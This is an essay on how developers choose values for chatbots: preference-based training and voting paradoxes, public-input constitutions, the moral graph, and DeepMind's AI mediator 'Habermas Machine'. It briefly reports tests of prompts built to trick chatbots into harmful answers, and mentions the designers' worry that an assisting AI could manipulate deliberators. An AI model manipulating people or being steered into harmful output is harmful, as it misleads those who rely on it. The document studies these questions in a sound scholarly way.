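A chatbot's answers depend partly on whose judgements its developer used in training, and the same chatbot may serve millions of people who disagree about abortion, free speech or how blunt an answer should be. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that developers should look for a fair way of choosing principles rather than try to find the true moral theory. Even a developer who found that theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and would be imposing it on them by building it into a powerful system. In practice, developers have relied heavily on counting preferences, though some have begun to ask the public for principles or reasons.

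### Training on preferences

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To improve its answers, developers show raters two responses to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual formula linking the scores, u, to the raters' choices is:

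P(raters choose a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If 80 percent of raters choose a over b, then a's score is higher by about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for Americans with low incomes. If 80 of every 100 users each lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain ten, mentioning it does more good than harm, because the gains total 200 and the losses 80. But a comparison records only which response users prefer, not how much it matters to them, so the response that leaves out the grant scores 1.39 higher. The gap would be the same if all 100 users were alike and each chose that response 80% of the time.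 The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether users disagree or are all slightly unsure.

With three or more responses, this kind of training can act like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count if the developer has unlimited data, compares all pairs equally often, and doesn't restrict which scores the model can learn. Real training only approximates these conditions.

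Suppose users ask a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal, and it can give an opinion, set out both sides, or decline to answer. Sixty of a hundred raters rank the responses in that order, from best to worst. The other forty rank setting out both sides first, declining second, and giving an opinion last.

| Response | Prefer it to an opinion | Prefer it to both sides | Prefer it to declining | Average |
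|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an opinion | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sets out both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Declines | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Both sides" wins, although 60 percent of the raters rank an opinion first. A developer might welcome this result, since nobody ranked "both sides" last. But if the 60 percent pretend to like "both sides" least, its average drops to 40 percent and their preferred opinion wins with 60 percent. Raters who care about the outcome may therefore have a reason to misreport what they think.

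Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each response. Their data mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about avoiding harm, without labelling which were which, and the researchers could tell from the estimates that the standards conflicted. They then tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts. When the researchers judged responses by the low end of the estimated range, this fell to 13 percent. Developers can use such ranges to detect some disagreements that a single score hides, but they still have to find out what the disagreements are about. The researchers also warn that simply favouring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

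### A cycle among three people

Now suppose Anna, Ben and Ruth have to choose one of the three responses for a chatbot that their valley will use.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Opinion | Both sides | Decline |
| Ben | Both sides | Decline | Opinion |
| Ruth | Decline | Opinion | Both sides |

Ruth thinks the chatbot should either stay out of the matter or say what is right, because setting out both sides can make a bad argument look as good as a good one. Anna and Ruth prefer an opinion to both sides, Anna and Ben prefer both sides to declining, and Ben and Ruth prefer declining to an opinion. Whichever response the three choose, two of them would prefer a different one. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which each person's ranking is consistent but the majority's is not. All three responses also have the same Borda count, so a reward model would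 score them equally, as if nobody cared which one the chatbot gave.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting rule can't remove this kind of problem entirely. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles. If there are at least three options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
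2. The collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
3. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates the second condition. When the sixty raters moved "both sides" below declining, the opinion overtook "both sides", although no rater had changed how they ranked those two against each other. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later showed that misreporting is also a general problem, affecting any non-dictatorial rule for choosing a single winner from three or more possible winners.

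A vote can still be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem, because a voting rule can work well for the rankings people actually have. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't rule out using reliable information about how much the Pell Grant matters to a poor student.

### How discussion can prevent cycles

Arrow required a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that his result is compatible with meaningful democratic decisions, because discussion can make the sets that cause problems for such a rule less likely. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, distinguishes substantive agreement about what to choose from meta-level agreement about how to understand the choice.

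For example, Anna, Ben and Ruth might come to agree that the question is how far a chatbot should go in judging for its users. The responses then lie on a line, with declining at one end, giving an opinion at the other, and presenting both sides in the middle. Ruth still wants the chatbot to decline, but she now ranks "both sides" second because it is closer to declining than an opinion is. "Both sides" then beats each of the other responses by two votes to one, although all three still have different first choices.

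Their rankings are now single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite point on a shared line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting doesn't produce cycles when an odd number of people have such rankings.

In *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea on Deliberative Polls, events like the weekend that Fishkin held near Dallas. They found that participants' rankings were closer to being single-peaked after discussion than before. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. In his 2006 working version, List reports that substantive agreement generally didn't increase, so the change wasn't merely a by-product of people coming to want the same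 thing. This is good evidence that people can make a vote more coherent by talking, even if they still disagree.

It is less clear how this happens. In *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) simulated group discussions and found that they led to "single-plateaued" preferences, which allow someone several equally good favourites, but not necessarily to single-peaked ones. People can also agree on what a question is about without changing their rankings. Ruth might accept the line and still think its midpoint is the worst place to stop. If the others talk her out of this only because her point about bad arguments doesn't fit on their line, they avoid a cycle by leaving her objection unanswered.

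### Three ways to choose principles

Gabriel compares three ways to choose principles for AI, two of which he takes from Rawls. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, which people in many cultures support for different reasons. But rights against violence give a chatbot little guidance about most questions, and rights to goods such as health care, which would give more, have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that the codes converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness. The codes interpreted these principles differently, and private companies wrote the largest share of them.

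Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the world's poorest people. The remaining option is social choice, which combines people's views either by continually adding up their preferences or by having them discuss and vote on principles. Voting shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, which a thought experiment can't do.

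Gabriel recommends combining these approaches in a process that can cope with widespread moral error. An overlapping consensus can't do this by itself, because it starts from what people already believe. Habermas made much the same objection to Rawls. Voting can also reproduce people's moral errors, so Gabriel's requirement gives developers a reason to let people criticize one another's views before they vote.

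### A constitution from the public

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares responses using a list of written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals they considered irrelevant.

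The software sorted voters into two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the proportion of one group that agreed with it by the proportion of the other, and kept those that scored above about 0.72. They chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. If 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.67 and fails, however popular it is overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that constitutions are easier for the public to understand and debate than raters' choices, but that this procedure still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group from being outvoted, but it gives little protection to a small minority spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement, it can score 0.81 and pass, even if that tenth are the people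 it would harm.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias than Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

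These results show that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable. They don't show how closely the model follows any particular principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also identified in earlier research. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Resolving such conflicts is often the hardest part of a moral question, and participants had no chance to do it together.

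### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman think Polis collects remarks too vague to guide a chatbot. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider. GPT-4 then asked what the participant pays attention to when making such choices, and summarized the answer on a "values card".

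Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the people had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other highly ranked values.

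The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89 percent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Women who had considered an abortion mentioned "Informed Autonomy" most often, and this value rose towards the top as more people took part. It did worse when the researchers simply counted votes. This suggests that a group can recognize relevant experience without choosing experts in advance, though it is only one example.

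Klingefjord and colleagues found just one small cycle, which they left out. This is weaker evidence of harmony than it sounds, because the graph has only 100 arrows for the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look plausible, so the researchers would need to test stories with each change reversed to find out how much its writing influenced people.

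Participants heard some reasoning, and 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. But they couldn't answer one another, and the interviewer sometimes changed the subject. When a participant began with "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about personal experience until it found a value behind the slogan. This made conflict easier to avoid, but it replaced a claim about what is right for everyone with a card about what one person attends to, which is closer to what Habermas calls an ethical view. Participants can't defend or refute the original claim in the graph.

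### What developers and researchers have done since

OpenAI supported the moral graph project through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which offered ten teams $100,000 each in 2023. In August 2025 the company reported on a survey of about a thousand people from several countries. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised some passages, but OpenAI itself decided which disagreements justified a change. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its principles. Anyone can criticize those reasons, but Anthropic has no obligation to respond to the criticism.

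Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preference rankings can't represent reasons. A ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another puts it below, but not that the first group thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while the second thinks dignity and safety come first. *Full-Stack Alignment* also argues that documents such as constitutions contain too little structure to support reliable moral reasoning. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" that would represent why people hold their values, though they admit this work is still mostly theoretical. Such a model could store Ruth's reason for rejecting "both sides", but someone would still have to respond to it.

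### Predicting what people would agree on

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Gabriel describes this as a combined version of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had matured together for longer. The AI would predict these wishes and follow them where they converged.

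The proposal resembles the universalization principle (U), which also concerns what people could accept under better conditions than their actual ones. Accurately predicting what people would think if they knew more has an advantage over asking them now, because they may share a terrible prejudice. Citizens of a slave-owning society might have endorsed slavery in a fair vote, but might not have endorsed it if they had known more.

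But this method doesn't require anyone to actually agree. Suppose the AI predicts that Ruth would accept "both sides" if she knew more, and she says she wouldn't. In a discussion, the others can only offer her arguments, which she may refute, whereas the AI can treat her refusal as a sign that she doesn't yet know enough. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this approach treats people as black boxes, and prefer an explicit record of values that people can inspect. Yudkowsky could reply that a good prediction would take every argument into account, including Ruth's. But the designer has to decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person. If those conditions guarantee that everyone reaches the right answer, they are the kind of empty idealization that Lafont criticized. If they don't, people need a way to find out when the prediction is wrong, and the obvious way is to let them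 object.

### Four questions about each procedure

Principles (D) and (U) both depend on what everyone affected could accept. These procedures fall short of them mostly in how people can respond to one another and in who makes the final decision.

| Procedure | Who takes part? | Can they challenge one another's reasons? | Can their views change? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D) and (U) | Everyone affected, or advocates for them | Yes | Yes, including views about their own needs | Everyone affected, by reasoned agreement |
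| Training on preferences | Raters | No | Not through discussion | The developer, using the raters' choices |
| Overlapping consensus | People whose doctrines support the principles | Not necessarily | They needn't | Whoever identifies the consensus |
| Veil of ignorance | Imagined parties | Only in imagination | Only in imagination | Whoever runs the thought experiment |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Only by adding a rival statement | Perhaps, after reading other statements | Voters, within the researchers' rules |
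| Moral graph | 500 Americans | No | Yes, through interviews and stories | Majorities, on pairs the software selects |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About a thousand people | No | Not through discussion | OpenAI |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Nobody directly | Only in a prediction | Only in a prediction | The AI and its designers |

It would be unfair to reject the real procedures for falling short of an ideal that no parliament meets either. But developers could come closer to it with fairly little effort. Huang and colleagues could have invited people who rejected a popular statement to explain why, and then asked everyone to vote again. Developers could also publish the proposals they turn down, give their reasons, and let people reopen a question. Participants would then have some influence over the rules of the procedure as well as its results.

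### The case for counting

If each of the 1,002 participants had addressed the others for five minutes, the meeting would have lasted more than eighty hours. Voting takes far less time, so a developer can include many more people and repeat the exercise when the model changes. The developer can also include people who would never give up a weekend to discuss AI, and whose absence would make a discussion less representative.

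Counting also respects what people say they want. A user who likes short answers doesn't owe anyone an argument for them, and a developer who overrules him because the user would think differently after a discussion is rather presumptuous. The user isn't making a claim on anyone else, so there is nothing for discourse to examine, and the developer can let each user choose.

Counting preferences on moral questions offers some protection from people who argue well. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, outnumbered women often spoke less than the men, but each woman still had a full vote.

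But counting protects people from an articulate minority by giving more power to the majority, who may not know how their choices affect others. The eighty well-off students probably thought they were only saying what they liked to read. The developer could have learned that more than taste was at stake only by asking the other twenty why they disagreed.

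## AI systems that mediate between people who disagree

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models to read people's written reasons for disagreeing and look for something they could all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes experiments with this system, called the "Habermas Machine", involving 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most procedures for choosing AI principles collect votes or short statements. The Habermas Machine also takes in people's reasons, although the people who use it never speak to one another.

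### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, who spend about fifteen minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with some justification.
2. A language model drafts sixteen candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen drafts.
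4. The software treats these predictions as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to get several winners, which the members then rank themselves.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the top-ranked statement.
6. The language model drafts revisions from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and the software holds new simulated elections.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the best of the first batch.

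This reward model also takes a particular person's writing as input, which an ordinary one does not, so it can predict that Anna and Ben will rank the same draft differently.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose three of five farmers want to take turns and two want the upper farms to go first. The model writes three nearly identical drafts for taking turns and one for the upper farms, and each of the three farmers likes a different wording best. If only first choices counted, the draft for the upper farms would win with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, each of the other drafts beats it by three to two, so one of those wins.

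Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. The system therefore succeeds largely by predicting what each person will approve.

### Results against human mediators

In each of 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The margin was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

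Tessler and colleagues also write that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness, but their detailed results support this only in part. The 155 judges thought these statements were clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarized the group's opinions or on whether they included the minority's view.

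In the main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check whether they liked it better only because they had worked for it, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques. These groups then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, which is good evidence that what people wrote made a difference.

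### Whether people came to agree

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. Across the three main sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In about 30 percent of rounds, people said they had moved closer to the group's opinion, and in about 60 percent they said they hadn't changed their minds.

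In a comparison experiment, 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Tessler and colleagues describe these people as having exchanged views directly, which is misleading because they couldn't reply to one another. They also wrote no critiques, unlike the people in the main experiments. The comparison shows that reading and rating other people's opinions isn't enough to increase a group's agreement, but it doesn't show that the machine does better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from having a common statement that people like, whoever writes it.

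Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 main rounds. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. To measure how much each side contributed to the statements, the researchers converted every text into numbers representing its meaning and placed it on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree". Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the initial statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

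So minorities got slightly more than their share after they criticized the draft. But the line shows only which side a text favours. A revised statement about the farmers' rota could add that "some of us have serious concerns" and so move towards Ruth's side without mentioning her point about large families.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers also recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, with help from the Sortition Foundation, an organization that runs citizens' assemblies. Participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023, and every group considered the same nine questions. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

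| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is fairly strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit didn't move.

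Tessler and colleagues conclude that bias in the AI didn't cause these shifts, because groups whose statements favoured one side weren't significantly more likely to shift towards that side. A test like this can easily miss a small effect, and it can't detect a model that takes a balanced position but presents one side's reasons more attractively. The participants also heard no experts and did no fact-finding, which takes up much of the time in an ordinary citizens' assembly.

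Little independent testing has followed. Palomo Hernández noted in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that only the design team had tried the machine. In their 2026 assessment, the designers mention promising early results from a similar tool that helps people write fact-checking notes on the social network X, which is a rather different task. They still don't know whether people would use the machine in good faith if a real political decision were at stake.

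### Writing to a draft instead of to a person

The procedure follows some of the rules of discourse better than most meetings do, and others hardly at all.

| Rule | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Anyone able to speak may join in | The researchers recruit the participants |
| Anyone may introduce any claim and express needs | Yes, on a question the researchers have approved |
| Anyone may question any claim | They can question only the group statement |
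| Speakers give a reason on request, or explain why they won't | Nobody can ask another member for one |
| Speakers assert only what they believe | The designers assume that they do |
| No pressure stops anyone from taking part | Members write in private, so there is little pressure from the others |

The farmer who depends on Ben for winter work could say what she thinks without him finding out. Nobody can interrupt her, and Ben's skill at public speaking doesn't give his vote extra weight in the reward model. Anyone worried by the talking times that Karpowitz and colleagues recorded has reason to see this as an advantage.

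But suppose Ruth writes that large families need more water, and this appears in the group statement as "households have different needs". Anna writes in her critique that this is a poor reason for changing the rota, because the council already helps large families. The sentence is vaguer in the next draft. Ruth doesn't find out what Anna's objection was, so Anna doesn't find out whether Ruth had an answer. In an ordinary discussion, Ruth would have to give Anna a reason for her claim. Here, none of the farmers wrote the sentence Anna is objecting to, so none of them has to defend it.

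A defender can say that the critiques do pass between people, though only through the machine, and that several more rounds might amount to a slow argument. This is a reasonable defence for very large groups, since most speakers in a meeting of a thousand people don't get an answer either. But the model selects which objections to pass on, and its training rewards statements that people rate highly. Including a correct but unwelcome objection may not help a statement's rating.

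Participants didn't choose the questions. A language model generated 10,000 from 175 examples, and the researchers kept about 5,500 after removing those they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that people in a democracy should control their own agenda. He grants that groups could use the machine on questions they had chosen themselves, so his objection is more to the experiments than to the machine.

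### The objection to aiming at agreement

Volpe (2025, *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*) argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with people's communicative autonomy. According to Zaghouani (2026, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*), Volpe thinks people have this autonomy only if they can contest how others represent their views. Volpe also thinks that the designers misread Habermas, who held that people must be open to agreement to argue at all, but needn't structure their discussion to produce it.

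Palomo Hernández says much the same and cites a 2022 essay in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and values political disputes because they improve people's beliefs. The machine's designers had credited Habermas with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement, which is close to what he said about truth in the early 1970s. But those conditions included an equal chance to criticize one another's claims, and the machine's users can't do that directly.

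Palomo Hernández goes further and claims that the machine fails unless it produces an agreement. This is too strong, because a group statement can report a disagreement, and members may endorse it as accurate. Still, a system selected for approval may favour statements that are easy to approve. All twenty farmers could endorse "Water is scarce, and we want to treat one another fairly" and still have to decide who opens the gate. The designers found the statements informative in groups of five, but worry that the machine would produce something short and bland for much larger groups.

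Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. This fits a 2022 predecessor, which could choose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. But the 2024 version uses rankings and ignores how strongly people feel, so it doesn't add up benefits. His criticism that the machine treats people's preferences as something to satisfy rather than examine is stronger. Many participants changed their views, but he attributes this to the machine's proposals rather than an exchange of arguments. The experiments can't show which was responsible, because the statements contained arguments from other members' opinions.

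Zaghouani also describes a broader criticism from Álvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who think that treating the problems of democracy as technical ones removes the politics from them and bypasses the organizations that connect citizens with governments. For instance, if the three families who lost their harvest had only written privately to a machine, they might never have learned that other valleys had the same problem. But an association could use the machine to find out what its own members agree on, and the designers suggest such uses in neighbourhood associations and political parties.

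### Habermas's answer

DeepMind hadn't asked Habermas for permission to use his name. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on the dispute in April 2025. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about the article, Habermas said that his name was apparently being used for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service, but the designers still call the system the Habermas Machine in their 2026 assessment. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) presents the dispute as a warning about technology companies.

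Habermas could be wrong about what his own theory allows, so his rejection of the machine doesn't show that it conflicts with the theory. But the theory supports his remark, reported in Renn's obituary, that people can't delegate understanding to a machine. A farmer who approves a draft has taken a position on a text, not on anything Ruth claims, so he hasn't reached an understanding with her. If the farmers took the draft to a meeting and argued about it, they could reach an understanding there, and the machine would only have helped them prepare.

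### What the designers think mediation can improve

The 2026 assessment, co-written by Iason Gabriel, starts from James Fishkin's observation that it is hard for a democracy to have mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation all at once. A high-turnout election, for example, achieves participation and equality, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and deliberation.

To let many people participate, the designers propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form a hundred groups of ten, and the machine would produce a statement for each group. It would then look for common ground among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which they couldn't do if one model processed a thousand opinions at once.

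Layers can distort the result, however. If each level followed its majority, a view could win with the support of six people in each of six groups in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The machine doesn't simply follow majorities, but it may still overlook a small minority spread across all the groups. If one person in each group has a failing well and the group statements don't mention it, nobody at the next level will know that there are a hundred such wells.

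The machine treats participants equally in that it counts each predicted vote once, but its predictions may be less accurate for some people than for others. Language models can have more trouble with people who write in non-standard English, for example. The designers suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. This would help people who notice a mistake, but someone who finds it hard to express her views in writing may also find it hard to correct a ranking of sixteen statements.

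The current machine contributes least to the quality of deliberation, because it doesn't check facts. If all five members wrongly believe that the channel doesn't leak, the machine may produce a well-written statement that relies on their mistake. The designers would like to add an AI system that answers factual questions, or one that helps people work out their views before the group begins. They admit that the second kind of system could also manipulate people.

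The designers acknowledge that private mediation deprives people of a chance to build trust by meeting, and they may need that trust to carry out what they have agreed. The designers also assume that people state their real opinions. But Ben might learn to exaggerate his demands so that the compromise falls closer to what he wants, much as voters can misreport their rankings.

AI can also assist people while they talk to one another. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase her messages, which she could accept, change or ignore. Her partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views, though neither changed position on the policy. In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, people moved closer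 together without talking. By Habermas's standards, improving how people talk to each other may well be better than bringing their opinions closer without discussion, so researchers shouldn't judge such systems mainly by how far opinions converge.

### Who would agree to take part

The people in DeepMind's experiments knew that an algorithm was writing the statements and had agreed to take part, but others might not agree. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. They described deliberative tasks to respondents and varied whether AI or humans would facilitate the tasks. People were less willing to take part when AI would be the facilitator, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. The difference was smaller among people who thought AI would benefit society and larger among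 those who saw it as risky.

Respondents judged a description of such a system, and some might change their minds after trying one. But if people who are unwilling to use one do not take part, the remaining participants will be unusually favourable to AI, even if the organizers have balanced the group by age, income and region. This bias matters most when the question is about AI itself, such as when a developer asks the public which principles a chatbot should follow. Organizers could offer a human mediator to anyone who prefers one, though this would be slower.

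### Endorsing a statement and examining its reasons

Suppose all twenty farmers endorse the statement "We should take turns, because each farm loses about the same amount of water to leaks." Some asked who measured the leaks and found the answer convincing. Others like the tone, or think the statement sums up the group fairly. DeepMind's researchers asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement, and all these farmers could truthfully say yes. The designers accept agreement that rests on such different grounds, because by "common ground" they mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Such agreement is enough for drafting an agenda, but it doesn't satisfy the discourse principle (D), because in discourse people would examine the reasons.

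An experiment could distinguish these kinds of endorsement. Researchers would randomly assign groups to one of two procedures. In the first, members would use the machine as they do now, but spend an extra twenty minutes adding to their private critiques before the final vote. In the second, they would also use the machine, but spend the extra twenty minutes answering one another's objections. After the vote, the researchers would tell half the members of each group something true that undermined a reason in the statement, such as a new measurement of the leaks, and tell the other half something equally surprising that had no bearing on it. Everyone would then vote again.

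People who relied on the reason should reconsider after the relevant news but not after the irrelevant news. Suppose 80 percent endorse the statement both among people who talked with each other and among people who wrote privately to a machine, and the irrelevant news changes almost nothing. If the relevant news lowers endorsement to 50 percent among those who talked but only to 75 percent among those who wrote, talking made people's agreement depend more on the reasons given. If endorsement falls equally in both groups, people can examine reasons about as well by writing privately to a machine, and the critics would have to give up much of their case.

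The result could still be misleading, because a farmer who has thought hard about the rota may have several good reasons for it and be right to keep her view when one of them fails. Researchers could therefore also ask each member to state and answer the best objection anyone in the group had raised. Judges could then score the answers without knowing which procedure the member had used.

They would need to know which objections the machine had left out of its statements. Zaghouani proposes tracing this by having the software delete one person's contribution, generate the statement again and check which clauses change. Participants could also challenge a clause that misrepresented them. Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint and hasn't yet tested it. With such a record, researchers could show Anna an objection of Ruth's that the machine had left out and see whether Anna still endorsed the statement.

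## Whether a language model can take part in discourse or speak for someone

Anna once told her sister that their mother had died in her sleep. In fact, their mother had been in pain for most of the night. Years later, Anna asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies, "You should tell your sister the truth." If a friend had said this, Anna could challenge its truth, its rightness and the friend's sincerity. What she can demand of the chatbot is less clear.

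### Three challenges to one sentence

The sentence presupposes some facts, such as that the sister doesn't already know. The chatbot has only Anna's word for them, but so would a friend who had never met the sister. A system that can check the facts may do better than a person. For example, a chatbot connected to a gauge could report the level of the channel more reliably than Ben.

Rightness is harder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, classify advice as a directive, which they consider correct if the listener has reason to pursue its goal. This works well for advice about pumps, but it leaves out the sister, who might rather not know. Anna can also ask whether the chatbot may properly tell her what to do. A friend may do so because of the friendship, but the chatbot has at most the permission Anna gave by asking, much like a newspaper's advice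 column.

Sincerity is the hardest requirement for the chatbot to meet. Habermas thought that only a speaker's later conduct could make sincerity credible. Anna can ask the chatbot again tomorrow, or describe the case from her sister's side, and if the advice changes she should distrust it. If the advice stays the same, that shows the system is consistent, but not that it means anything by its advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take no position on whether such systems could have minds, but they are wary of chatbots that claim to have feelings. They make an exception for a therapy program that writes "I'm sorry to hear that", if this helps the patient and she knows she is talking to a program.

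Suppose Anna follows the chatbot's advice, and her sister is devastated and wants someone to answer for it. In *AI enters public discourse* (2024), Paolo Monti argues that the people who develop, use and spread these systems share a responsibility to disclose AI authorship and to check the systems' validity claims. But people who share a responsibility can easily leave it to one another. The developer can explain why its chatbot generally favours honesty, but nobody at the company has thought about this family. So Anna has to answer to her sister, and she can do that only if she understands the chatbot's reasons and accepts them herself.

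### Communicating without being a communicative agent

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots produce convincing conversation without being communicative agents. His argument is roughly this:

1. Communicative agents make validity claims on the basis of their own relations to the world, to other people and to their inner lives.
2. They can also reconsider the rules they act on when someone gives them good reasons.
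3. A chatbot has no such relations, because it produces text from statistical patterns in what people have written.
4. It can adjust its replies, but it can't question or revise the guidelines its developer has imposed.
5. So it isn't a communicative agent.

The third step is weaker for a system with a gauge or a camera, though a gauge doesn't give it a relationship with Anna's sister. The fourth step is partly too strong. Monti says a chatbot can't contest its developers' ban on a word, but many chatbots will readily write a criticism of a rule they follow, even though the rule stays in force. A flight attendant can't change the safety regulations by criticizing them either, but she can become convinced that they are wrong and resign.

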